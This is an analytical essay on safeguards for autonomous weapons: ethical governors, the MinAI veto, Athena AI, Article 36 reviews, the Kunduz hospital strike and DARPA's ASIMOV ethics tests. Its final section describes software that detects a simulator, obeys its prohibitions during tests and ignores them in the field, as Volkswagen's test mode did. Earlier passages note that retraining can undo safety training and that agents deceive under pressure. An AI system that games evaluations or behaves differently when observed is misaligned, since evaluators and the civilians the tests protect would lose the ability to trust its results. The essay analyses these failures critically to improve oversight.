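The two versions of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* differ on what a robot should do when it cannot authenticate its ethical rules. In the 2016 version, a failed check disables the robot, while in the 2018 version it disables only the ethics and the robot carries on "without explicit ethical behaviours". The authors do not give a reason for the change. It makes some sense for driverless cars, because a car that shuts down on a motorway is dangerous and a rule that someone has tampered with may be worse than no rule.

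In the experiment, the choice of default would have made no difference, because without its Ethical Layer the assistant had no goal and would have stood still. For an armed drone, the two defaults are nearly opposites. A drone that fell back on "no explicit ethics" would lose its prohibitions but keep its missiles, targets and orders. An officer who wanted to remove the prohibitions would only have to make the check fail.

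If the drone held its fire instead, the officer would gain nothing by making the check fail. This default would also partly answer Matthias, because the army would need a working governor to fire the weapon. It would then have its own reason to maintain the governor, as a mill owner does with a speed governor. The army could still load bad rules and authenticate them.

Arkin's published rule gives some protection, since a governor that lost all its constraints would block every attack. But a governor that lost only its prohibitions could still permit attacks, so a partial failure is more dangerous than a complete one. A safer design would check that all its prohibitions were present before permitting any attack. This check needs no moral reasoning, and neither do the factory machines Cave et al. describe, which shut down when a person enters.

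Holding fire can be dangerous. An enemy who jammed the link to the server could disarm every robot that depended on it, and soldiers relying on those robots for cover might die. An army could run the check before launch instead, but the check would then miss any change made during the mission. After the first deaths, commanders would probably ask for a way around the default. In Poulsen and colleagues, Ben Byford, who presents a podcast on machine ethics, similarly worries that a machine with only built-in safety features may do nothing in a situation its designers did not foresee. That could be a serious fault in a care robot. For a weapon, doing nothing is usually less dangerous than firing wrongly, unless it is defending someone.

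Readers who commented on Winfield's 2016 post suggested ways to avoid relying on one piece of ethical software. One proposed several separate safeguards, including a processor wired directly to the motors that would shut them down if it predicted harm to a human. A weapon could not use that rule, since its purpose is to harm some humans, but it could have several independent checks on its targets. Another reader proposed combining the ethical score with a score for effectiveness, so that anyone who reversed the total would get a robot that was bad at doing harm. This would protect against someone simply reversing the total, but not against a programmer who understood the code well enough to change only the ethical part.

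### Written rules and learned values

The Nao's ethics were easy to reverse because a programmer had written them in one place. A machine that learns its values from examples may have no such place, because its values depend on a very large number of numerical settings that nobody wrote individually. Much of the recent work on learned values belongs to AI alignment. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, distinguish this field from machine ethics by its aim of making AI behave as humans intend. For a weapon, those humans would be its creators, so an aligned weapon could carry out their intentions even if those intentions were bad.

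*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues that a machine could acquire virtues by imitating good examples, and that it would not want to change them because they would be part of its character. The argument is philosophical, and nobody has tested it on such a machine. Even if it is right, the machine's not wanting to change would not stop people from retraining it. Experiments with language models have shown that a modest amount of further training can undo much of their safety training. Retraining takes more skill and equipment than editing a line of code. That difficulty might stop a lone officer in the field, but not an institution that owns the model.

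Learned values can also fail without tampering. According to *The Shadow Self* (2026), which tests language models that act as agents, extensive safety training does not rule out risky behaviour, particularly under high pressure. The risks it examines include deception, coercion and encouraging violence. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that full alignment is impossible, and that developers should aim to keep the remaining safety risks acceptable. In war, the civilians who bear such risks seldom decide whether they are acceptable.

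Written rules have a clearer advantage in inspection. An inspector can compare two versions of a written rule and see what changed. With a learned system, the inspector could see that the numbers had changed, but would have to test the machine to find out what the change did, and might not think of the right situations to test. Byford argues similarly in Poulsen and colleagues that machine learning may make a system's intentions impossible to interrogate, whether or not the designer meant well. If the creators are the people under suspicion, ease of inspection matters more than how hard the values are to alter, because the creators can alter either kind of system.

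In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson propose a compromise in which machines learn an ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree. The machine can cite the principle to justify its actions, and people can examine the cases behind each clause. Such a principle would be about as easy to inspect as a written rule, and presumably about as easy to change. The Andersons also hold that a machine should not act autonomously where there is no consensus on the right behaviour. For weapons, this would rule out autonomous decisions about proportionality.

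## Weapons designed to refuse attacks on protected people

A weapon could refuse some unlawful attacks without judging proportionality. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose software that recognises protected signs, such as a red cross or a gesture of surrender, and aborts an attack even if a person has ordered it. They call this "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. Jai Galliott is a former Australian naval officer who studies military ethics, and Jason Scholz was chief scientist of a research centre that develops autonomous systems for the Australian military. Their proposal is the strongest constructive reply to the objection that a weapon's creators may not act ethically, because the software restrains the operator.

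### A narrow veto

Galliott and Scholz have in mind incidents such as a missile striking a Red Cross facility, or a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. In their design, an attack would go through these steps:

1. People choose a target through their military's normal procedures and send it to the weapon.
2. The weapon's sensors search the target area for protected symbols, people who are surrendering and people too badly wounded to fight. The weapon can also carry the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites.
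3. If the software detects something protected that the targeting staff did not expect, the weapon abandons the target and follows a failsafe instruction.
4. The software logs what happened so that people can review it.

A bomb that has already left the aircraft has to land somewhere, so the failsafe instruction would need to include a safe place to steer it.

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with "maximally-just" AI, which would reason about everything the law permits, forbids or requires. Their main example of the latter is Arkin's ethical governor. The governor needs necessity scores, a damage table and a set of obligations, while MinAI needs only a short list of things to avoid, which programmers write permanently into the code. They argue that more complex moral reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors, particularly when interests conflict. They conclude that armies have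 a moral duty to develop MinAI, but no duty to develop maximally-just AI.

The veto's main advantage is that its mistakes do little extra harm, because the software never selects anyone to attack. If it misses a red cross, the weapon carries out an attack that would have happened anyway. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the weapon spares a lawful target. This can still lead to deaths, for example if soldiers under fire had called for the strike. Crews who trusted the veto might also check their targets less carefully.

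The veto would also restore some of the protection lost when armies replace soldiers, who can refuse orders, with robots. A pilot who wanted to bomb a marked hospital would have to find someone willing to alter the missile or its instructions.

Altering the instructions may be easy, however, because the veto responds only to protected signs that are unexpected. Galliott and Scholz included this condition so that targeting staff could still attack an ammunition store if they had established that the enemy had painted a false red cross on it. A dishonest officer could use the same exception to bomb a real hospital, by recording its red cross as expected. The veto is therefore much better at preventing mistaken attacks than deliberate ones, although the officer's entry might later serve as evidence.

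### Athena AI and the Australian method

Athena AI, software built by an Australian company, recognises protected people and objects, but it advises operators and does not overrule them. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, whose design drew on the MinAI proposal from the start of the project in 2018. It looks for signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury, and alerts the operator that a person or object is not a lawful target. According to the engineering magazine Create, it can also compile a "no-strike" list of United Nations, medical and refugee sites in an area.

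The method in the paper's title comes from a report that the Australian defence organisation published in 2021, after a workshop with more than 100 people from 45 organisations. The report sets out five questions to ask about any military AI: who is responsible for it, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions.

For the developers of Athena AI, answering these questions involved several kinds of work:

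- They designed the software around difficult targeting decisions that a former military lawyer had written up as scenarios.
- They held workshops with philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human error, which produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months.
- They worked through a questionnaire about their data, including what would happen if the system mislabelled something.
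- They keep a table of ethical risks that names the person responsible for dealing with each one, and by when.
- They keep records that link each neural network to its training data and test results.

Commanders and operators remain legally and morally responsible for their decisions. Under the method, they should train until they know when to trust the software, when to check its information against other sources, and how to interpret its confidence ratings.

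This is a good way to catch careless mistakes, and it leaves a record that an investigator could follow. It is weaker against a developer who wants to hide something, because the project team reviews its own table of risks. The people involved also overlap. Scholz co-wrote the MinAI proposal and the 2021 report, and both he and Stephen Bornstein, a co-founder of Athena AI, co-wrote the case study. Roberson and colleagues give no performance figures and leave a robust evaluation to later testing.

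### Evidence of performance

The most favourable evidence comes from the company. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Bornstein says that Australian government scientists assessed Athena AI in an exercise with soldiers who direct air strikes. Civilians and other protected people changed roles during the scenario, and he says the software led to "both faster and more lawful decisions", but he gives no data. A company leaflet, Athena AI (2023), lists independent reviews by the scientists' agency and by Deakin University but does not include their results.

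An independent experiment was less encouraging. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in August and September 2024. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and used a mouse to control a simulated gun. In each clip, a stranger carrying either a gun or a harmless object, such as a camera, approached or walked past friendly soldiers. The cadets had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels that imitated Athena AI's, some had deliberately wrong ones, and others had none.

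The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one set of clips, the cadets did far worse when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, so they often shot an unarmed person. If the published model is a standard logit, they decided correctly about nine times in ten when he had the rifle, but only about three times in ten when he had the camera. Software like Athena AI is meant to prevent such shootings, but correct labels did not measurably help.

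The cadets may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The clips varied clothing, gender and what the stranger was holding, but not protected symbols, so the results do not show whether a soldier would respond to an alert about a red cross.

If soldiers do ignore correct alerts, that is a reason to build a veto into the weapon, where it works whether or not anyone reads the screen. But it would also mean that wrong labels did less harm than critics of such software tend to expect.

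Recognition software can also help people attack. The US company SightLine Applications bought Athena AI in March 2025, and Unmanned Systems Technology's *SightLine Acquires AI-Enabled Computer Vision Specialist* (2025) lists fire control as one of the software's uses. Bornstein mentions both "reliable target locks" and a "wave-off" if a civilian enters the strike radius, and he insists that humans must authorise attacks.

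### Legal review under Article 36

The main official check on a new weapon is a legal review by the state that wants it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The defence ministry's own lawyers typically conduct the review, with advice from engineers and doctors. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure, appoint an outside inspector or require the state to publish its conclusions.

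There is no official register of reviews. Published estimates have usually put the number of states known to conduct them regularly at fewer than 20, although more than 170 have joined the treaty. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Other states may conduct reviews in secret, and outsiders have no reliable way to know whether they do.

Reviews of this kind work better for rifles than for software. According to Galliott and Scholz, reviewers have traditionally assessed a weapon's technical performance, assuming that people will decide when to use it. If the weapon makes some of those decisions, reviewers have to test the decisions too. Roberson and colleagues say that reviews usually come late in purchasing, when there is little chance to improve the design, and recommend starting them during early development. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*,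 Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues consider the reviews inadequate for autonomous weapons.

The official commentary on the treaty, published in 1987, extends the duty of review to weapons that a state modifies after approval. Adding a veto to a missile would therefore require a new review, and by the same reasoning removing one should too. Changes after approval are a particular difficulty because the state that wanted to remove the veto would also conduct the review.

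It is less clear whether changing a setting counts as a modification. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt point out in *Taming the Killer Robot* that people can change the settings of an AI-based weapon during a mission, "even seconds before impacting the target". They see this as an advantage because the weapon can follow the latest decisions of legitimate leaders. No lawyer could review a change in those few seconds. A state could instead approve a range for each setting in advance and require a new review for anything outside it, although somebody would still have to check that units stayed within the range.

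Some weapons might also change without anyone adjusting their settings. The ICRC (2026) warns that if machine learning alters how a weapon functions after activation, its users may be unable to predict or limit its effects, which could make it indiscriminate by nature. A veto with a fixed list of signs avoids this problem, as long as the recognition software does not keep learning in the field.

Galliott and Scholz suggest making the ability to recognise protected objects a recommended standard in Article 36 reviews, and sharing the code and training images worldwide. This would make cheating somewhat harder, because outsiders could test the published software and question any manufacturer that left it out. However, they still could not confirm that a particular missile contained the published version.

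### The Kunduz hospital strike

Early on 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff, according to MSF (2016). It is a useful test for a veto because the law specially protects hospitals, and the US military and MSF both published accounts of what went wrong.

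CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, summarised the official inquiry. The aircraft was supporting US special forces, who were supporting Afghan troops. Its intended target was an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital. The crew mistook the hospital for that building, and neither they nor the troops on the ground realised that the aircraft was attacking a medical facility. The inquiry blamed human errors, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment, as well as fatigue.

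General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, told reporters that the aircraft had taken off without a normal briefing or the information that would have identified protected sites (The Guardian, 2015). He also said that, about a minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the hospital's coordinates as those of the target. The headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match.

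MSF's account concerns what the US military could have known. MSF last sent the hospital's coordinates on 29 September, and My Central Oregon reports that, according to the charity, the Pentagon and the US Army confirmed receiving them. Staff put two large MSF flags on the roof the day before the attack. When the attack began, they phoned military authorities to try to stop it. The US military said the strike lasted about 29 minutes, while Geographical Imaginations' *Surgical strike* follows MSF in saying it lasted more than an hour.

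Software that looked only for a red cross might not have prevented the attack, because the flags on the roof were MSF's own. Even a correct emblem can be hard for a sensor to detect at night. *A next generation protective emblem (2024)* explains that a hospital may use a flag that is visible to infrared devices, or identify itself with lights, radio signals or radar beacons. MSF's flags were presumably ordinary cloth. The gunship also fired unguided shells, so the veto would have had to be in the aircraft's fire-control system.

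Galliott and Scholz's other suggestion, loading the locations of protected sites into the weapon, would have been more useful:

| Recorded failure | Would recognising a red cross have helped? | Would checking the aim point against a stored no-strike list have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew mistook the hospital for another building | Probably not, since the roof had MSF flags | Yes, if the list included the hospital |
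| The aircraft took off without its no-strike information | No | Only if the missing list prevented the guns from firing |
| Headquarters did not notice that the coordinates matched its list | No | Yes, because software makes this comparison automatically |
| Communications and equipment failed | No | Yes, if the list and the check were on board and working |

The second row again depends on the default, because the crew would have had to go back for the missing information only if the guns stayed locked without it.

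The US military adopted a similar but simpler remedy. According to CENTCOM, staff verified the coordinates of MSF's and similar facilities, and aircraft systems now carry the no-strike database from the start of a mission. This does not require artificial intelligence, but it does not by itself stop a crew from firing, whereas a veto would.

This assumes that the strike was a mistake. MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack appeared to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", although MSF acknowledged that it did not know what had happened in the cockpit or the chain of command. If someone had deliberately chosen the hospital, a veto would have helped only if that person could not delete the hospital from the list or mark its presence as expected.

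Outsiders could not settle the question independently. MSF (2015) asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body set up under Additional Protocol I, but the US and Afghan governments had not consented. Three US generals from outside Afghanistan conducted the official investigation and interviewed more than 65 witnesses. Their report went to Campbell, the commander of the forces under investigation. In U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), he approved some general findings and disapproved others as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. As in a weapons review, the state was examining its own conduct, though this does not show that Campbell hid anything.

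The inquiry led to action against 16 service members, including letters of reprimand and a removal from command. CENTCOM said that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes that some interpretations of international law would not require such intent. A veto's log, like Arkin's, could have helped with the question of intent by showing whether anyone had overruled a warning about the hospital.

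### False signs and unmarked civilians

An enemy who knew about the veto could disguise military sites and vehicles with a red cross. Doing so to kill or capture opponents is perfidy, which Additional Protocol I prohibits, but not every enemy obeys the law. Galliott and Scholz reply that false signs might even help an army, because its staff could ask the Red Cross which sites were genuine and investigate the rest. This could work for buildings but would be much less practical for recently marked vehicles. Real ambulances would also be in danger if soldiers came to assume that most crosses were false.

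An enemy might also deceive the software without deceiving people. In one experiment, researchers put markings that looked like wear and tear on stop signs, and a neural network misread every sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Similar markings could stop a weapon from recognizing a hospital's red cross. Galliott and Scholz cite another group that found no errors when it tested the same signs on software that first locates objects in a scene, as a weapon would have to. They admit that this needs more research. They also argue that making the code public would help people find and fix its weaknesses, but it would also help an enemy find them first.

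A more serious limitation is that most civilians carry no protected sign. Even a veto system that recognised every red cross would not have protected the people in the taxi in Arkin's scenario, or the family killed in Kabul in 2021. Athena AI also tries to recognise non-combatants, but the critics cited by Wood (2025) doubt that machines can read the subtle cues involved. Operators might also take the absence of a veto as evidence that a target was lawful, when it would only mean that the software had found nothing on its short list.

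### Removing the veto

Whoever installs the veto can remove it, and false alarms would give them a reason to. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 attacks are about to hit a marked site by mistake, and that the veto stops all 10 but also wrongly aborts 2% of the others. It would block about 200 lawful attacks while preventing 10 disasters. These numbers are invented, but such mistakes are rare enough that even an accurate detector would produce more false alarms than correct ones. The commander would receive 200 complaints from troops who did not get the strike they needed, but might not know that the other 10 attacks had been about to hit a marked site such as a hospital.

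Galliott and colleagues reject the assumption that armed forces would be unwilling to regulate themselves. They argue that democratic countries test new weapons thoroughly and have their own reasons to discard unreliable ones, and that a ban would leave development to militias with fewer scruples. Their argument is a reasonable defence of a well-run army, but it does not help when an army's leaders want to attack protected people.

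Such leaders might not even have to tamper with the software. Most armies would introduce the veto gradually, so for many years they would have some missiles with it and many older weapons without it. An officer who expected the new missile to refuse a target could order a strike with an older weapon instead.

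## DARPA's attempt to measure ethical performance

An army that fits its weapons with an ethical governor or a veto needs a way to test how well it works. In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, announced a programme to develop such tests, without building weapons itself. The programme is called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), after the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. An Article 36 review determines whether a weapon is lawful, whereas DARPA wanted to measure numerically how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a particular weapon copes with it.

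### The programme and its contractors

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), set out a 24-month programme in two phases. In the first year, contractors would break ethical principles down into things a computer can measure and try their tests in simulation. DARPA could then choose to pay for a second year, in which the contractors would simplify the tests, make the scenarios harder and compare the simulations with data from real sensors. DARPA limited the work to autonomous weapons because it considered them the most demanding case.

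DARPA (2024) named seven contractors on 19 December 2024: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). CoVar represents scenarios and commanders' intentions as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, and hopes to calculate a difficulty rating from them. Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use language models to generate scenarios that are increasingly ethically difficult for a system. UNSW leads a project with Arizona State University to judge whether particular systems are ready for the battlefield, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. Kitware (2024) announced a $3.9 million contract and a team that includes the University of Pennsylvania and the simulation company Duality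 AI. DARPA's budget request allotted $5 million to the programme for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, The New Republic reports.

Lockheed Martin and RTX, formerly Raytheon, are among the world's largest weapons makers. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that the award to RTX read like a headline from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Peter Asaro, asked whether he worried that military contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, told the magazine, "I mean, they do anyway." DARPA's rules reduce this conflict of interest somewhat, because contractors had to try out their tests on open-source or otherwise inspectable algorithms, and a government team would check the results. But a company that helped write the test would still know better than its competitors how to pass it.

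DARPA's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. On that view, even a failed programme would be informative, as long as DARPA published the results.

### From five principles to observable quantities

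The tests start from five principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and could also withdraw. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, a paper by members of Kitware's team, use a wording that comes to roughly this:

| Principle | Requirement | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Users |
| Equitable | Take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Organisations |
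| Traceable | Use methods, data and documents that others can audit, and make sure the relevant staff understand the technology | Organisations and their staff |
| Reliable | Define the system's uses, and test its safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life | Organisations |
| Governable | Build the system so that it can avoid unintended consequences and people can switch it off if it misbehaves | Organisations and engineers |

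All five principles are duties of people, but a simulated flight shows only what the machine does. One of DARPA's examples for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. An evaluator could look for evidence of this in the training data and design documents, and DARPA asked for measurements covering a weapon's whole life, from development to maintenance. But the developers write the design documents. The principles therefore require trustworthy creators, and testing the machine cannot confirm that its creators are trustworthy.

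Contractors turn each principle into measurements in stages. They divide it into "key attributes", divide those into values, actions and behaviours, and then derive "observables", which are quantities a computer can record. For example, object detection is an attribute, detecting objects relevant to the task is a behaviour, and detecting a specific vehicle is an observable. Diller and colleagues ended up with 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables, many of which count towards more than one principle.

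People make a choice at every stage. DARPA's table of examples puts the ability to switch off a misbehaving system under "reliable", while the wording above puts it under "governable". That difference is probably harmless, but omissions may not be, because anything without an observable doesn't affect the score. DARPA's list of possible observables, which it described as partial, includes no-strike lists, estimates of collateral damage and the ability to move to another target, but not signs of surrender.

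### Scenarios, test ports and readiness levels

In the version by Diller and colleagues, a test runs as follows:

1. A tester describes a mission and a scene in ordinary language, such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns the description into settings for a simulator.
2. Other software generates thousands of variations, changing the weather, the quality of the GPS signal or the number of bystanders.
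3. The weapon's software carries out the mission in each variation, using simulated camera images and other data.
4. The evaluators record what the software does and some of the information it used.
5. A scoring program compares these records with the observables.

The internal information in the fourth step comes from "test ports", DARPA's term for points where evaluators can read what is happening inside the weapon's software. Suppose a drone does not attack a convoy beside a hospital. Nobody can tell from outside whether it recognised the hospital or failed to detect the convoy. A test port could show which objects the drone had detected and how much harm it had estimated. DARPA wanted to use this information to judge a weapon's ethical decisions separately from its technical performance. It suggested that evaluators might one day count ethical false positives and false negatives, as engineers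 already count errors in image recognition.

The results are "autonomy readiness levels". DARPA took the idea from technology readiness levels, which date from the 1970s and rate how close a technology is to practical use. A weapon would get a separate level for each principle, perhaps 5 for "responsible" and 8 for "equitable". DARPA left the number of levels and their definitions to the contractors and did not plan to complete a scale within the programme. Kitware's team scores difficulty from 0 to 100.

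### The targets and the meaning of "correct"

DARPA set targets for the tests themselves:

| Measure | What it counts | Phase I target | Phase II target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios and algorithms that the test can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of similar trials that give the same, or the correct, level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far contractors can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage | None | Not yet decided |

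In DARPA's example for coverage, a test scores 800 of 1,000 scenarios, or 80%, which just meets the first target. In the compactness example, the number of inputs a test needs falls from 100 to 40, which gives 100/40, or 2.5. For repeatability, DARPA imagines 50 similar scenarios with minor differences, such as a missing test port or radar in place of an infrared camera. If only 30 return the same scores, repeatability is 30/50, or 60%, which is short of the 34 matching scores needed for the first target and the 48 needed for the second.

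The example uses the number of scores that match, but DARPA's table of targets uses the number of times the test "returns the correct level". If 30 of the 50 trials put a drone at level 5 and the other 20 put it at level 4, the matching rate is 60%. But if level 4 is correct, the test was right only 40% of the time. A test that put the drone at the same wrong level in all 50 trials would score 100% for matching and 0% for correctness. The definition of coverage has a similar ambiguity, since DARPA counts a scenario if the test measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error", and a test can be wrong without producing an error message.

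There is no independent standard for checking an ethical score, as a known weight can be used to check a bathroom scale. Under DARPA's plan, the contractors propose the levels and the scoring, and a government team drawn from DARPA, the armed services and the military testing community judges whether the results are acceptable. In practice, the correct level is whatever those people agree on. This may be good enough for clear cases, such as firing on a marked ambulance, but for proportionality the agreed answer would be one institution's view of a question on which honest officers disagree.

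Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same gap in *SEED-SET*. They come from MIT and Saab and include leaders of their ASIMOV team, although it is unclear whether ASIMOV paid for the paper. Their method tests autonomous systems in civilian settings such as electricity supply and firefighting. Since subjective ethical evaluation has no true values to check against, they have an evaluator compare the outcomes of two scenarios and pick the better one, then build a score from many such comparisons. To save time and money, they use a language model as the evaluator and give it a written description of what the people concerned would prefer. They assume that users report their true ethical preferences. That is reasonable for a city's firefighters, but an army under pressure to make a weapon look good might describe preferences that suited the weapon.

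### A drone that marked targets near bystanders

Diller and colleagues ran the most detailed public example of such a test. They wrote simple software for a four-rotor drone that searches an area and reports military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 simulated configurations, which varied the drone's direction of approach, how well hidden the targets were, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were.

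The drone classified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, but it did badly at refraining from marking targets close to civilian bystanders, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. This is a success for the approach, because the drone would have passed a test that counted only completed missions. But the researchers wrote both the drone's software and the test, so the result does not show how the method would perform on a manufacturer's weapon.

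The score can also mislead. Each observable has a difficulty that depends on the scenario. In every run, an attribute's score is the lowest difficulty among the observables that the drone passed, and its "confidence" is the share that it passed. Diller and colleagues give this example:

| | Difficulty | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable 1 | 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Observable 2 | 80 | Passed | Passed |
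| Observable 3 | 50 | Passed | Passed |
| Score for the attribute | | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | | 3/3 | 2/3 |

The drone's average score is 40, with an average confidence of 83%. If it had passed everything in both runs, it would have scored 30 with a confidence of 100%, so failing the easiest part of the test raised its score. The researchers report confidence separately so that failures remain visible, but a seller could leave it out of a brochure.

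The confidence figure can hide a serious failure when it combines many observables. If it counted each of the 135 observables once, a drone that failed the same one on every run would still have a confidence of 134/135, or about 99%, even if that one concerned bystanders. Diller and colleagues found their drone's weakness by looking at individual attributes.

The people who use the test can also change its difficulty ratings to suit their needs. In another example, a drone looks for vehicles in light rain and slightly thicker fog. The rain has a difficulty of 20, the fog 30, and the time of day and altitude have higher ratings. The lowest rating counts, so a successful flight earns 20. This rule is cautious because one hard condition cannot make an otherwise easy flight look difficult. But if somebody raised the rating for light rain from 20 to 60, the fog's rating would become the lowest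 and the same flight would earn 30. Readers could therefore learn very little from an army's scores unless it also published its ratings.

Rain and fog also make a target hard to see, which is different from making a decision hard to justify. It is difficult to decide whether to attack a wounded fighter crawling towards a rifle, even on a clear day when he is easy to detect. DARPA had said that it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well their cameras recognise objects. The bystander test comes closer to this, but much of the published difficulty scale still concerns how hard targets are to see.

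### The commander's intent

In the call for proposals, "military operational values" are the principles and standards that guide military personnel during operations. DARPA describes following the commander's intent as a key part of the programme. A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits. Testing this is sensible, because a drone that kept attacking a bridge after the enemy had retreated would be obeying its orders literally but defeating their purpose. DARPA also had a practical reason to include such values, since it reported that some of its recent programmes had performed better with them.

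The difficulty arises when the commander's intent is bad. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a hospital because it treats enemy wounded. The tests are supposed to include the law of war and no-strike lists, so a drone that obeyed should score lower. For the second phase, DARPA planned scenarios involving perfidy and commands that pose ethical dilemmas under the law of war. A weapon that refused the order could therefore score higher on a well-made test.

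An order can be unjust without breaking those rules, as in a war of conquest fought within the law of war. A government might also issue lawful but very permissive rules of engagement, under which many civilians near military targets die. Drones that followed the rules and carried out the commander's intent would score well in both cases. DARPA asked contractors to consider the principles on when going to war is just, but a drone's sensors can't detect whether a war is just, and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to lower a weapon's score for taking part in a war the Pentagon was fighting.

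DARPA also planned an outside group on ethical, legal and societal implications, with members from different fields. The group would help define the test conditions, advise contractors on how to break down the values, and review how the algorithms performed. DARPA committed to reviewing the group's input but gave it no power to reject a test. DARPA also did not intend to set up a formal federal advisory committee, which would normally have to hold open meetings. If the group objected that a score rewarded obedience too highly, DARPA could proceed anyway, and the public might not learn of the objection.

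Somebody also has to decide how much each value counts when values conflict. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose calculating the weights from the simulations. They work at UNSW Canberra, where the leader of the university's ASIMOV project is based, though again it is unclear whether ASIMOV funded the work. They argue that a measure that hardly varies does little to separate one option from another, so if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should get less weight. That may help a commander choose between equally deadly plans, but the right response may be to reject them all.

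One of their formulas also seems to work against their stated aim. They want a measure to count for less if it varies by a similar amount under every course of action, yet the formula gives such a measure the most weight. With two courses of action, a measure whose variance divides equally between them has an entropy of 1, and one whose variance divides 90:10 has an entropy of about 0.47. Between the two, the first measure would receive roughly two-thirds of the weight. Akay and colleagues leave the final choice to the commander and assume that the commander has already approved the measures, but few commanders would notice that a formula had changed the weight given to casualties.

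### Volkswagen's test mode

A dishonest maker can cheat even a good test, as Volkswagen's diesel scandal of 2015 showed. The company's software detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers. On the road, the software turned the emission controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

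The laboratory tests measured the exhaust accurately, so better instruments there would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable equipment on ordinary roads. When regulators asked about the results, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting the truth.

A weapons maker could have similar reasons to cheat. A contract might depend on a high readiness level, but a cautious weapon might disappoint the troops who use it. The software could detect signs of a simulator, such as unnaturally clean images or activity on the test ports. It could then apply every prohibition during the test and ignore some in the field.

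ASIMOV's tests would in one respect be harder to cheat than the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated. The emissions test followed a published sequence of speeds that a programmer could build into the software. A generator that produces tens of thousands of different scenarios makes it much harder to prepare for each one. However, to cheat, the software only has to recognise that it is in a simulator.

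Test ports would help more because they would show evaluators what the weapon detected and how it estimated the harm, as well as what it decided. A dishonest maker would then have to fake a consistent chain of reasoning instead of only the decisions. But the maker decides what to connect to each port, so a port might display a careful estimate of civilian deaths that the firing decision never uses. Evaluators could check for this by changing the estimate and seeing whether the decision changed.

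Evaluators with full access to the code could also search for a test mode. They would need time and suspicion, because a test mode can be mislabelled. The documentation for Volkswagen's engine software described the cheating function as related to acoustics. In a neural network, there might be no readable line of code to find. DARPA required algorithms whose workings evaluators could inspect, but it hoped the results would eventually apply to closed systems too. A more recent DARPA call, for a testbed that studies AI behaviour in simulated markets, relies only on a system's outputs, without direct access to the model. Such a test would be cheaper and work on more systems, but it would make a hidden test mode much harder to find.

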